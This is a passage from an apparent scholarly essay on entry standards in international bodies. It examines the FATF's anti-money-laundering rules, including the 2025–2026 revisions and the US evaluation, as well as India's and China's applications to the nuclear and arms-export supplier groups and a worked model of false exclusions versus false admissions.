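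In a 2008 article, Sharman asked why more than 170 countries adopted such similar laws when many of them had little to gain. The article concentrates on Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, three small states with offshore financial sectors, and draws on interviews and fieldwork with people who wrote the laws or had to work under them. Sharman compared the costs of the new system, such as extra regulators, compliance staff and lost business, with its identifiable benefits, and found that the costs were larger in all three countries. The laws had produced little visible reduction in crime, and small administrations had to divert scarce skilled staff to run them.

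The comparison leaves out an important benefit to people outside Vanuatu. When a foreign official hides stolen money there, the victims live in the official's country, and they gain if Vanuatu stops it. A policy can therefore benefit the world overall even if Vanuatu loses by it. People in the affected firms also have reason to stress the costs. Neither point weakens Sharman's finding that national benefits do not explain why the laws spread.

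Sharman explains the spread by three mechanisms, all involving power, of which coercion is the most obvious. With the Kerry Amendment, a 1988 law, the United States had already threatened to shut out foreign banks whose governments would not negotiate in good faith over sharing information. In June 2000, the same month it admitted Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the FATF published its first list of "non-cooperative" places, naming fifteen after having considered only non-members.

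The mechanism that Sharman calls mimicry involves no threat. Officials in a new or poor state copy the standard laws, often with help from foreign advisers who bring a model text, because a respectable government is supposed to have them. The remaining mechanism is competition, in which an offshore centre adopts the rules because it believes investors will avoid a place without them, especially once its rivals have them. That belief depends partly on the lists, so competition and coercion are hard to separate in practice. In all these cases governments changed their laws, so the rules constrained them in the sense used here. But a law adopted mainly for foreign readers may have little effect at home, and counting laws doesn't show which ones have an effect.

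### Documented customers and cash economies

The 1990 text asked banks to identify a client from "an official or other reliable identifying document". In Sweden or Canada this was a small burden, since nearly every adult had such a document and most already had a bank account. In countries where many people have no birth certificate, formal address or payslip, the same rule keeps them from opening accounts. They keep using cash or informal money transmitters, and their payments leave no record for investigators to follow. Lin, in a policy paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists a shift deeper into mainly cash-based informal economies among the problems the FATF needs to address. In the World Bank's 2017 survey of financial habits, about a fifth of adults without an account gave missing documents as one reason.

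South Africa faced this problem soon after joining the FATF in 2003. Its new rules required banks to verify customers' home addresses, but many poor South Africans lived in informal settlements where houses had no address. In 2004 the government exempted low-value accounts from the address check, and banks opened several million basic accounts. The exemption added very little risk, because few serious launderers would use an account that can hold only a small balance. The original rule had caused false exclusions like those that entry standards can produce, but of people rather than states.

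The FATF's rules did not forbid such exemptions. Since 2012 the Recommendations had required countries to match their measures to the risk and allowed simpler checks where the risk was low. Few banks made much use of this freedom, because a regulator may fine a bank for taking on a money launderer but is unlikely to punish it for turning away a farmer without papers.

In February 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 1 and related text to change that calculation. It replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" as the standard for matching measures to risk, partly to match the language of financial inclusion. More importantly, countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where risks are lower, which had been optional. Supervisors must also take account of what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that the bank does not add unnecessary checks. Never meeting a customer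 in person had counted as a warning sign, but the revision treats such customers less strictly if the bank takes suitable precautions. New guidance on financial inclusion followed in June.

These changes leave the duty to identify customers in place, so a bank in a cash economy still has to find a reliable way to establish who somebody is. It also still answers to a supervisor who may worry more about a bad evaluation than about people being excluded from banking. The effect of the changes will depend largely on whether evaluators mark countries down for excessive checks as readily as for weak ones. In June 2026, thirty-six years after the founders wrote the rule, the FATF (2026) admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer. This gives the people most familiar with the problem a place in the discussion.

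### Whether the founders meet their own standard

The Recommendations also require that authorities can identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names appear on the paperwork. A shell company, which has no real business, can hold a bank account and property while hiding that person. Tax havens have long had the worst reputation for selling such companies.

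Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this reputation by trying to buy shell companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as consultants who wanted a company but preferred to keep their identity private, and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 company-formation firms in about 180 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from a low-risk customer, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, offered extra money for secrecy or mentioned the international rules. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and whether it asked for certified identity documents, as the FATF's standards require.

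Nearly half of the replies, 48%, did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. To compare groups of countries, the authors calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company. This is the inverse of the chance that any one approach succeeds:

average number of approaches = 1 ÷ (share of approaches that produce an offer)

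| Where the firm was based | Average approaches needed | Implied chance per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4% |
| Developing countries | 12.0 | 8% |
| OECD countries | 7.8 | 13% |

An anonymous company was about three times as easy to get in the rich countries as in the tax havens. Firms in developing countries also followed the rules more often than those in the OECD. Telling a firm about the international rules made it no more likely to follow them, and offering it extra money made it less likely to demand documents.

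The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Providers in the havens had also spent a decade under foreign pressure, and many needed a licence that they could lose. Most American agents who set up companies had no legal duty to identify the owners. The results therefore reflect the law in these places as much as the honesty of the firms. This strengthens the point about the founders, who had pressed small offshore centres to adopt a rule that the largest founder had not imposed on its own company agents.

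In 2016 the FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership. They rated it only partially compliant on customer checks and on reports of suspicious transactions, which are two of the five Recommendations that teams visiting an applicant country consider essential. Customer checks improved after American banks had to start identifying the owners of corporate clients in 2018.

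Congress tried to close the gap in company ownership disclosure with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The Act required roughly 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, beginning in 2024. In March 2024 the FATF raised the American rating on company ownership to "largely compliant". A year later the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies and issued an interim rule that exempted them. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) reports that FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

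Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their owners unless the owners are American, according to *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A launderer can avoid this requirement by setting up an American company. Banks also lost a database they had hoped would help them check their customers, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026).

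Evaluators visited the United States in March 2026, when the interim exemption was already in force. The FATF (2026) published the evaluation jointly with its regional bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) reports that it rates American results on ownership transparency as Low and places the country under enhanced follow-up, which means closer and more frequent reporting. Pycraft also describes a separate request to the National Archives that would let officials dispose of ownership reports already filed. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) notes that the evaluation also found a weakness in the regulation of professionals outside the financial sector.

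The United States got this rating for failing to ensure that its authorities can get accurate ownership information quickly, not for organising its system differently from other members. The ownership standard, as revised in 2022, lets a country keep a central register or use another mechanism, provided the authorities have that access. Britain chose a register and opened it to the public in 2016. The United States has abandoned most of its register without a substitute that satisfied the evaluators.

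It will not lose its membership over its rating, and the rating alone is unlikely to put it on the grey list. Under the earlier triggers, a country needed low marks on six of eleven measures of results, or low or moderate marks on nine, with at least two of them low. The FATF can list members, as it did Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but it has never listed any of the fifteen founding countries. This partly reflects real strengths. The United States, for example, prosecutes far more launderers than most countries do. But an applicant has to satisfy the existing members before it can join, whereas a founder whose performance declines keeps its seat and vote while it is asked to improve.

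### Who gets a say

About 40 members write the standards, and more than 200 jurisdictions apply them. No low-income country is a member, and South Africa is the only member from Africa. The legal scholar Saby Ghoshray argues, as U4 reports, that this imbalance has produced standards that tend to reflect the circumstances of developed countries. The African Union has complained that many governments lack the money and expertise to carry out the Recommendations in full. The record on identity documents supports these criticisms. The founders had no need to think about customers without papers, and the FATF was slow to correct the omission.

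Matthew Stephenson, a law professor who writes about corruption, replied in 2021 that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could weaken the standards. On this view, the strength and content of the rules matter most, and the institution should be built to protect them. Jurisdictions that earn money from secrecy could use their votes to weaken the rules against it. The FATF's consensus rule increases the danger, because 200 vetoes would make it very hard to tighten any standard.

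Stephenson makes a good argument against 200 vetoes, but it does not show that the present members are the right ones to hold them. Even when there were only sixteen of them, the founders weakened their own text by letting countries choose between permitting and requiring reports of suspicion. Members also still pursue national interests. David Lewis, a former head of the FATF's secretariat, complained after leaving of constant pressure from member governments to fill posts with their own staff. There are also many options between an equal vote and no voice, and a country that cannot block a rule can still explain why it will fail in a cash economy.

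The FATF has recently moved slightly in that direction. Its regional bodies already attend the Plenary as associate members, and in February 2026 the FATF (2026) agreed on measures to give them a greater voice. Jamaica and Nigeria have taken part as guests, representing themselves as individual countries, and a new advisory group brings together the regional bodies' chairs.

The FATF has also reduced the pressure on the poorest countries. Under criteria it announced in October 2024, a country with a poor evaluation gets priority for review if it is a FATF member, if it is on the World Bank's high-income list and has more than two banks, or if it has financial assets above $10 billion, up from $5 billion under the earlier guideline (FATF 2024). The least developed countries normally do not get priority unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. Small size therefore now protects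 many economies from being listed, though it still keeps them out of the FATF, whose members decide what the lists are for.

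## Nuclear and arms-export supplier groups: written factors and members' votes

Four supplier groups coordinate most of the world's controls on weapons-related exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Australia Group covers materials for chemical and biological weapons. In each group, as at the FATF, an applicant has to meet a written standard, and any existing member can still refuse it. India has joined all but the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China has joined only that one. Comparing their records helps separate the effect of the written standards from that of the votes.

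### The nuclear group's factors for admission

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. India had made the plutonium for the device using Canadian technology and American heavy water, as Kimball recounts in *Indian Membership in the NSG*. The main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

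The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments. Its *Participants* page lists five factors these governments consider when another state asks to join.

| Factor | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Can supply goods on the group's control lists, or has them pass through in transit | Whether the state's trade matters to the group's work |
| Adheres to the guidelines and acts on them | Export conduct |
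| Has export control laws in force | Whether the government can stop a firm from selling |
| Belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, complies with it and, "as appropriate", has full-scope safeguards | Legal status and openness to inspection |
| Supports international efforts against weapons of mass destruction | General policy, as the members judge it |

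Full-scope safeguards are IAEA inspections of all of a state's nuclear activities, including those that use no imported equipment.

These are factors rather than strict criteria, and the distinction matters a good deal in India's case. The text does not require a candidate to meet any particular factor, although most admitted candidates have met most of them, according to Hibbs (2016) in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*.

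The first admission rules, which date from 1993, did not mention the treaty. They required a consensus of members and, normally, adherence to the guidelines (Balachandran, Kazi and Patil, *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2016). Members did expect full-scope safeguards, and they admitted Argentina in April 1994, a month after its safeguards took effect and before it had joined the treaty. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1997), a paper that the members wrote and the IAEA circulated, lists the treaty as a factor. The formal rules of 2001 added the clause on safeguards.

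The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates the participation of seven states to 1974: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. Three of them were then outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would have failed the test of treaty membership that later applicants faced. West Germany joined the treaty in May 1975 and Japan in June 1976, but France stayed out until 1992, so it helped to run the group for some seventeen years without meeting that test.

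The other founders wanted France in the group partly because it was outside the treaty. A committee of treaty members was already coordinating nuclear exports, but France, a major supplier, did not take part. Hibbs adds that some founders were ready to include other suppliers from outside the treaty, to show developing countries that the group was not a cartel.

The founders of 1975 had no common position on the treaty, so the treaty factor did not begin as codified practice. By 1997 France had been a party for five years, and every member either belonged to the treaty or had accepted equally binding commitments, according to the IAEA paper. Members put the condition in writing once it was no longer awkward for any of them. The words "as appropriate" also accommodate the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which have never had to open all their facilities to inspectors.

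Members have been more cautious about conditions that some of them do not meet. The working group that drafted the 2001 rules considered adding ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Many members supported the idea because it would have been only one factor among several. Balachandran and colleagues attribute its omission partly to strong opposition from members that had not signed or ratified the protocol. In 2016, according to diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016), several governments wanted to add signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. All 48 members had signed that treaty, but India and Pakistan had not. Requiring ratification would have embarrassed the United States and China, which have signed but never ratified it.

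### India's application

From 1992 the group's members agreed to sell nuclear equipment and material to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if they had full-scope safeguards, which India lacked. In 2005 the US administration decided to seek civil nuclear trade with India anyway, and it spent three years persuading Congress and the other suppliers.

On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that protested, according to Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that opposed the deal. The day before, India's foreign minister had pledged to continue a voluntary halt to nuclear tests, not to use nuclear weapons first, to work for a treaty ending production of bomb material, and to follow the guidelines of the nuclear and missile groups. India also promised to separate its civilian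 nuclear plants from its military ones. Balachandran and colleagues count 17 power reactors, built or under construction, that India was not obliged to open to inspection, and say it volunteered to open eight of them.

The exemption allowed India to buy but did not give it a vote on the rules. In November 2010, President Obama announced support for Indian membership of all four supplier groups. *India's NSG Membership* (Biswas, 2015) reproduces the joint statement, which said that India would move towards full adoption of the groups' export controls and that the United States would, in return, encourage "the evolution of regime membership criteria".

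In May 2011 American officials gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group a confidential paper with two options for admitting India, according to The Hindu. Members could redraft the factors so that they would "accurately describe India's position", or they could leave the text alone and recognise that the factors had never been mandatory. Hibbs's reading of the text confirms that they were not mandatory. Redrafting them would have oddly reversed the founders' habit, since members would have been writing a standard to match a favoured applicant's practice instead of their own. The paper also assured members that admitting one country would set no precedent for others.

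Kimball replied that the Americans wanted to dumb down or ignore the standards to keep a presidential promise, and would get nothing from India in return. Other critics accepted that members might consider India if they required enough of it. Goldschmidt and Dalton (2011) wanted India, Pakistan and Israel, the three nuclear-armed states that have never joined the treaty, to show they were like-minded by meeting objective non-proliferation criteria.

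India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan soon followed. The members discussed the question in Seoul that June but didn't agree, and decided to keep consulting. A further meeting in Vienna in November began a process that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016) describes as the group's first formal attempt to settle how states outside the treaty might take part. China wanted the members to agree on a general formula before considering individual countries. The formula had to apply to all states outside the treaty without discrimination and keep the treaty as the cornerstone of the system. The Hindu took this to rule India out. A formula could conceivably meet China's terms, but China would have to agree that it did.

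Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat acting for the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, tried to write an entry standard for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* describes his draft of 6 December 2016, which set out commitments these states would make to supplement their applications. They would have to keep civilian nuclear facilities strictly separate from others and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, according to International Business Times India. India had already promised much of this in 2008, so the draft suited it. Grossi also proposed that a state admitted under these terms should not block another applicant from outside the treaty, which would have stopped India from vetoing Pakistan. Kimball told NDTV (2016) that Pakistan could still object, because it would have to meet the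 same conditions as India and then win its own exemption before it could trade.

The members did not adopt the draft. Scroll.in (2019) reports that in June 2019 a Chinese spokesman said the members would not discuss any particular state until they had a plan acceptable to all, and concluded, "So there is no blocking of India." The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the same history as repeated refusals because India and Pakistan are outside the treaty. Either way, India is still not on the list of participants ten years after it applied, and in June 2026 it was still collecting endorsements. The India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reports one from Slovakia during a visit by India's prime minister.

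### What treaty membership shows about a state

There is a good case for the treaty factor, because the group's guidelines are voluntary, whereas the treaty legally binds its parties to require safeguards on the nuclear goods they sell. Some parties have cheated, but Hibbs points out that those caught face consequences under their legal obligations.

The treaty also affects what buyers want. Almost every country has renounced nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology as part of the bargain. Kimball warns that some might choose differently in future if India, Pakistan and Israel can have both. According to a 2011 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the United States promised India security of fuel supply on terms it had never offered to the states that gave up weapons. Someone who shares this concern can accept that India is a careful exporter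 and still oppose its admission, because membership would reward it for staying outside the treaty.

Kimball also worries that once India had a vote, it could use the consensus rule to block members who wanted to withdraw the 2008 exemption if India tested another weapon.

The best case against the factor is Biswas's argument that treaty membership predicts conduct badly. France was outside the treaty in 1974, when a French company contracted to build Pakistan a plant that could have produced 100 to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. France abandoned the project soon after it joined the suppliers' group, although it was still outside the treaty. Iraq and Iran ran secret programmes while they were parties to the treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. China, a party to the treaty and a member of the group, sold Pakistan two more reactors after 2004. Biswas calls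 that sale a clear violation of the guidelines, while China says an agreement from the 1980s covered it.

India has no comparable record of helping others develop nuclear weapons. Biswas and Balachandran and colleagues work at Indian policy institutes, but Hibbs, who does not, agrees that concerns about India have other grounds, mainly its years of denouncing export controls as neocolonialism. India has largely answered that complaint by changing its policy. But it cannot meet the treaty factor by improving its export controls, because the treaty's 1967 cut-off date would require it to disarm before joining.

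India's record as a buyer is worse than its record as a seller, since its 1974 test used technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. The French example is also more complicated than Biswas suggests, because the United States was pressing France hard to drop the Pakistani contract. Keeping India out of the group does not free its exporters from the rules, because India has promised to follow the guidelines. Israel, also a non-member, has formally made the same promise.

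Treaty membership is therefore a poor test of whether a state will sell carefully, but a fair test of whether admitting the state would reward it for refusing to renounce nuclear weapons. The members have never said which of these they are testing. Avoiding such a reward was a stronger reason for the test before 2008, when the members gave India most of the trade that other countries had earned by renouncing weapons. In 2011 they banned sales to India of the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, as The Hindu reported. Beyond that, they mainly withhold a vote, access to shared information and some respectability.

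### How the other three groups treated India and China

The missile regime, which the Group of Seven founded in 1987, is not based on a treaty. Its members say they consider whether a newcomer would strengthen non-proliferation, has shown a lasting commitment to it and enforces effective export control laws. India changed its national control list to follow the regime's, applied in 2015 and joined in June 2016, the same week the nuclear group failed to agree in Seoul. In the spring of 2017 India added the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists to its own, and it joined the Arrangement that December. It joined the Australia Group in January 2018.

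The content and timing of these reforms fit the exchange that the two governments had announced in 2010, which is good evidence that entry standards made India change its rules. The standards were not the only cause, since India had begun to align its lists before 2010 as part of the nuclear trade deal.

| Group | Treaties among its admission factors | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent | Applied 2016, still outside | Joined 2004 |
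| Missile Technology Control Regime | None | Joined 2016 | Applied 2004, still outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological and chemical weapons conventions | Joined 2017 | Outside |
| Australia Group | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Joined 2018 | Outside |

Wassenaar's members admitted India even though the group's founding document also lists adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the factors they consider. This is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the treaty factor alone keeps India out of the nuclear group. The two groups differ in other ways, however. Wassenaar deals mainly with conventional arms, so the treaty is less closely related to its work, and China has no vote there.

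China promised in 1992 to observe the original guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and in 2002 it published a control list that closely followed the regime's own. When China applied to join in 2004, the members did not agree to admit it. American officials argued that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology and that the Chinese government did too little to stop them.

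The nuclear group admitted China that same year. Its members had similar worries, Hibbs writes, because Chinese firms had supplied sensitive nuclear technology to countries that were trying to build weapons. But China had been in the treaty for twelve years and met the factor that India cannot. The members also overlooked that China's letter promised to follow the guidelines "once admitted into NSG", although the rules require an applicant to adhere to them before it joins, as Balachandran and colleagues point out. If Biswas is right about the later reactor sales, the group was wrong to admit China by its own standard.

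The missile regime's members looked beyond China's published list and considered what Chinese companies were selling, which is a more direct test of the regime's purpose than any treaty. But the contrast with India does not prove that they judged both countries by conduct alone. Although both had aligned their lists, the United States campaigned for India and against China.

### Terms that founders did not have to meet

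The missile regime is the clearest example of members asking more of others than of themselves. From 1993 the United States generally supported a new member only if it gave up military missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states were exempt. Argentina scrapped its Condor missile and joined that year, and South Africa ended its long-range missile and space-launcher programmes before it joined in 1995. The United States, Britain and France, all founders, kept far larger missiles. India joined in 2016 without having to give up ballistic missiles that can fly thousands of kilometres.

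This constrained South Africa substantially, and it served the regime's purpose, since there are now fewer long-range missiles than there would otherwise have been. But the rule spared the nuclear-armed founders from the start, and later an important partner, so it depended on more than the danger of the missiles.

Grossi's draft for the nuclear group would have had a similar effect by requiring applicants outside the treaty to strictly separate their civilian and military facilities. France did not have to offer this in 1975, when it was also outside the treaty, and the treaty does not require it of any recognised nuclear-weapon state. Hibbs suggests also asking India for legally binding promises to observe the treaty's main duties, including the duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. He treats the two countries differently because France was free to join the treaty with its weapons,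 and the other suppliers expected that it eventually would. India cannot join with its weapons, so its promises would have to substitute permanently for membership.

Newcomers to the Australia Group must also have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The founders could not have satisfied this condition when the group first met in 1985, because the convention opened for signature eight years later. The condition creates little unfairness, because the existing members joined the convention too.

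### Whether votes matter more than written standards

When India first sought to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2015, Italy reportedly delayed its entry because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing two fishermen. India's missile export controls had little to do with the delay. The second marine went home in May 2016, and India became a member a month later.

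If such cases are common, the written standards may be secondary, and friendship between governments may decide who gets in. Davis's finding that geopolitical alignment predicts membership better than policy performance supports this. *The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt 2020), Davis's fullest published test with a colleague, covers 231 organisations with an economic role between 1949 and 2014.

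The dataset has 570,695 records, one for each state, organisation and year, showing whether the state was a member. It excludes organisations that any state can join, and regional bodies for states outside the region, so members had a choice in the remaining cases. States were members in 36.9% of the records.

The main measure of alignment was the share of an organisation's members with which a state had a formal alliance. Other measures were whether the state was allied with the organisation's largest economy, how closely its whole set of alliances resembled the members', and how similarly it voted to them at the United Nations. Trade with the members was a proxy for the economic reasons to cooperate.

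Alliances predicted membership even among states with similar trade ties. Raising the share of allied members from about 15% to 42% increased the probability of membership by 5.9 percentage points on average, and an alliance with the largest economy increased it by 12 points. Friendly governments may form alliances and join organisations for the same reasons, so Davis and Pratt also looked at 68 states whose alliances had changed by at least ten in one year. In the following years, these states were more likely to join organisations with their new allies and less likely to join those of their former allies.

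To compare the strength of the two motives, they used a finite mixture model. It assumes that each record comes partly from a process driven by alliances and partly from one driven by trade:

probability of membership = w × (probability based on alliances) + (1 − w) × (probability based on trade)

The weight on the geopolitical explanation, w, is between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.25 for one state, whose alliances imply a 60% chance of membership and whose trade implies 20%. The combined probability is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. The model estimates the weights from the data, and they can vary with the Cold War, how democratic the state is and the organisation's approval rule.

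On average, the geopolitical explanation had a weight of 44.1% and the economic one 55.9%. When Davis and Pratt measured ties with the largest economy instead of with all members, the geopolitical weight rose to 56%. It was about 30% for democracies and 51% for other states.

Nearly two-thirds of the records behind these figures describe states that were outside the organisation that year, and most of the rest describe states that had joined earlier and stayed, so the figures do not show that friendship decided 44% of applications. Alliances did, however, also predict new entries when Davis and Pratt examined those separately. The remaining 56% represents trade ties. It does not measure the influence of written standards, because a country can trade heavily with an organisation's members while breaking all of its rules. Davis and Pratt did not compare applicants' laws with the conditions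 for entry, so their study does not show how often a state that met those conditions stayed out.

They found that alliances mattered less in organisations with "stringent" accession, which they defined as admission that needed a supermajority, unanimity or the approval of a special committee. This definition covers how members vote rather than how demanding the conditions are, so the result does not show that tough standards keep politics in check.

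Davis and Pratt's sample does not include the supplier groups, because they are not economic organisations with a founding charter. Davis and Pratt found that the link between alliances and membership was more than twice as strong in security organisations as in economic ones. They still concentrated on economic bodies, because the members' political interests and the body's own business are hard to tell apart in a security body. For example, a government that refuses to share missile intelligence with a rival may be acting out of political favouritism or protecting the secrets that the group exists to protect.

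Alliances alone do not explain who belongs to the nuclear group. The Soviet Union was the adversary of every other founder, and Russia, China and Belarus are all members today. Hibbs wrote in early 2016, three months before India applied, that no government had ever used its national interest to obstruct a consensus in favour of a candidate. That record partly reflects the group's habit of examining a state's export controls and discussing its case before deciding on it.

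By 2015, India also had support from countries including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Japan, Australia and Canada, according to Biswas. Under a consensus rule, this support counts for less than Davis and Pratt's averages would suggest, because admission depends on the applicant's standing with the least friendly member. However, the rule does not explain why a member objects.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand offer a partial test of whether members' votes follow the written factors. All three protested against India's 2008 exemption, but later let India into the missile regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. Their concern was nuclear trade with states outside the treaty, which is what the written factor describes, and they cannot have been objecting to India in general.

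No such test is possible for China, which has no vote in the other three groups. Balachandran and colleagues think its appeal to the rules deserves little weight because China has treated them loosely itself. Its sales as the main nuclear supplier to Pakistan, another state outside the treaty, support that suspicion. The American campaign for India likewise shows that the United States could bend the same principle for a partner. But even if China's motive is rivalry, the treaty factor makes its position far easier to defend, because it can oppose India for a decade by citing a treaty that almost every country has joined, without mentioning Pakistan.

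An applicant's options for answering an objection also depend on the written standards. India brought its control list into line with the Wassenaar Arrangement's about seven months before it joined. Italy dropped its objection once the marines had left India. But India cannot meet an objection based on the treaty without giving up its nuclear weapons, so its supporters can only try to persuade the other members to change the standard or overlook it.

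## When resemblance to the founders is evidence of safety

India's application turns on whether a state that differs from the existing members can be just as safe to admit. Critics of entry standards that copy the founders' practice make a more general complaint, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The condition names the means by which the founders achieve the body's purpose.
2. Other means achieve that purpose equally well.
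3. Some states use those other means, and the condition keeps them out.
4. So the condition keeps out some states for reasons unrelated to the body's purpose.

The ferry body's inspection rule fits this pattern when it excludes the state that relies on sensors. The complaint succeeds there because the example assumes that the sensors work. Founders judging a real applicant cannot assume that, and they have a reasonable reply at each step.

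### How founders could answer the complaint

Means and purposes are hard to separate. The oil reserves that the International Energy Agency requires are strictly a means, but few people would call them arbitrary. Using the same means can also be part of the purpose. If ferries sail between member states and port officials rely on one another's safety certificates, foreign officials can't easily tell whether a ferry with an excellent but unfamiliar certificate is safe. This is a good reason to require practices that members must share in order to act together, but a much weaker reason to set conditions on what a state does at home, such as which ministry employs the inspectors.

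Founders can also object that it is hard to show that other methods work as well as theirs. A good record is weak evidence when a body exists to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a well-run ferry system has a 1% chance of a major sinking each year and a badly run one has a 5% chance. The well-run system has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going a decade without a sinking, and the badly run one has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), so most badly run systems would pass a ten-year test. Founders can't always say which parts of their own practice prevent disasters, either. Krause, a budget researcher at the Overseas Development Institute in London, observed in 2013 that there is hardly ever good evidence of exactly why an institution works. When founders can't identify which parts matter, they have some reason to ask newcomers to adopt the whole practice.

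But by the same arithmetic, the founders' clean decade is equally poor evidence for annual inspections. Where results are easier to measure, quite different institutions sometimes perform alike. For example, the Dutch state mostly pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running the schools through a large central ministry. Dutch pupils still score at or slightly above the OECD average, as Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) point out in *Looking Like a State*.

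A founder might add that the condition keeps nobody out for good, because an applicant can adopt the founders' means. The state with sensors could also inspect its ferries once a year, and if inspections take little effort, it has little reason to complain. This argument weakens as compliance gets harder. India could meet the nuclear group's treaty factor only by giving up its nuclear weapons. More often the applicant can comply but has to divert skilled staff, as small states did to carry out the FATF's rules, while the founders have no extra work to do.

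Even if a condition keeps out states that use other, equally effective means, the reason for it may still be related to its purpose, contrary to the complaint. Founders cannot see directly whether an applicant's safeguards work, so they may be using the familiar form as evidence that they do. Similarly, a lender may ask for payslips because borrowers who have them may repay more often, even though many people without payslips would also repay. Whether resemblance is good enough evidence depends on how often it misleads and how well the members could judge without it.

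### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 60 states apply to the ferry body. Forty have adequate safeguards, and 16 of those 40 have them in the founders' form, an annual inspection by a national ferry office. The other 20 have inadequate safeguards, although 4 of them have a ferry office and an inspection law on paper.

Resemblance is some evidence of safety here. Of the 20 states with the founders' form, 16 (80%) are adequate, compared with 67% of all applicants. But lacking the form is poor evidence of danger, because 24 of the 40 states without it (60%) are also adequate.

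If the founders require the form, they refuse the 24 of 40 adequate states that lack it and admit the 4 of 20 inadequate states that have it. Suppose they instead require a result and send reviewers to judge whether each state achieves it. Careful reviewers pass 90% of the adequate states and 20% of the inadequate ones, so they wrongly refuse 4 states and wrongly admit 4. Lax reviewers, who may be short of time or reluctant to offend anyone, pass 50% of the inadequate states and so wrongly admit 10.

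| Entry rule | States admitted | False exclusions | False admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' form required | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Result required, careful review | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Result required, lax review | 46 | 4 | 10 |

Careful review is plainly better than the form condition, since it avoids 20 false exclusions and adds no false admissions. Lax review avoids the same 20 false exclusions but adds 6 false admissions, so the choice depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a false admission costs r times as much as a false exclusion, the form condition is better when

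24 + 4r < 4 + 10r

This simplifies to 20 < 6r, so the form condition is better once r is greater than about 3.3.

Critics of form conditions therefore need to show that the members could run a review that catches most unsafe states, because counting the safe states left outside is not enough. Defenders have to argue that any practicable review would be lax and that admitting an unsafe state is more than 3.3 times as harmful as excluding a safe one.

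Defenders who prefer the form condition because false admissions are so dangerous have good reason to want a review as well, since the form condition admits 4 states whose inspections exist only on paper. If lax reviewers also examined the 20 states that have the form, they would on average remove 2 of the 4 inadequate ones and wrongly refuse 10% of the 16 adequate ones, or 1.6 states. Leaving aside its cost, the review is worth doing whenever r is above 1.6 ÷ 2, or 0.8.

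The value of r depends on what members receive. In a supplier group, a careless member gets sensitive information and can block tighter rules, so a false admission may do many times more harm than a false exclusion. In a body that mainly inspects its members, joining brings a state's weak system to the inspectors' attention, so admitting an unsafe state may do more good than harm. The chemical weapons ban's open entry makes sense for this reason.

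### What a familiar form offers

The example leaves out the work of reviewing, which is the founders' best practical argument. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a country has an inspection law and a ferry office. Finding out whether its ferries are safe takes visits, interviews and accident data that the applicant may not have collected, and the reviewers would have to do this sixty times. A small secretariat may manage only lax reviews.

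Similar institutions also make joint work easier. When a ferry sinks between two countries, investigators lose less time if each country has a staffed office with the same powers.

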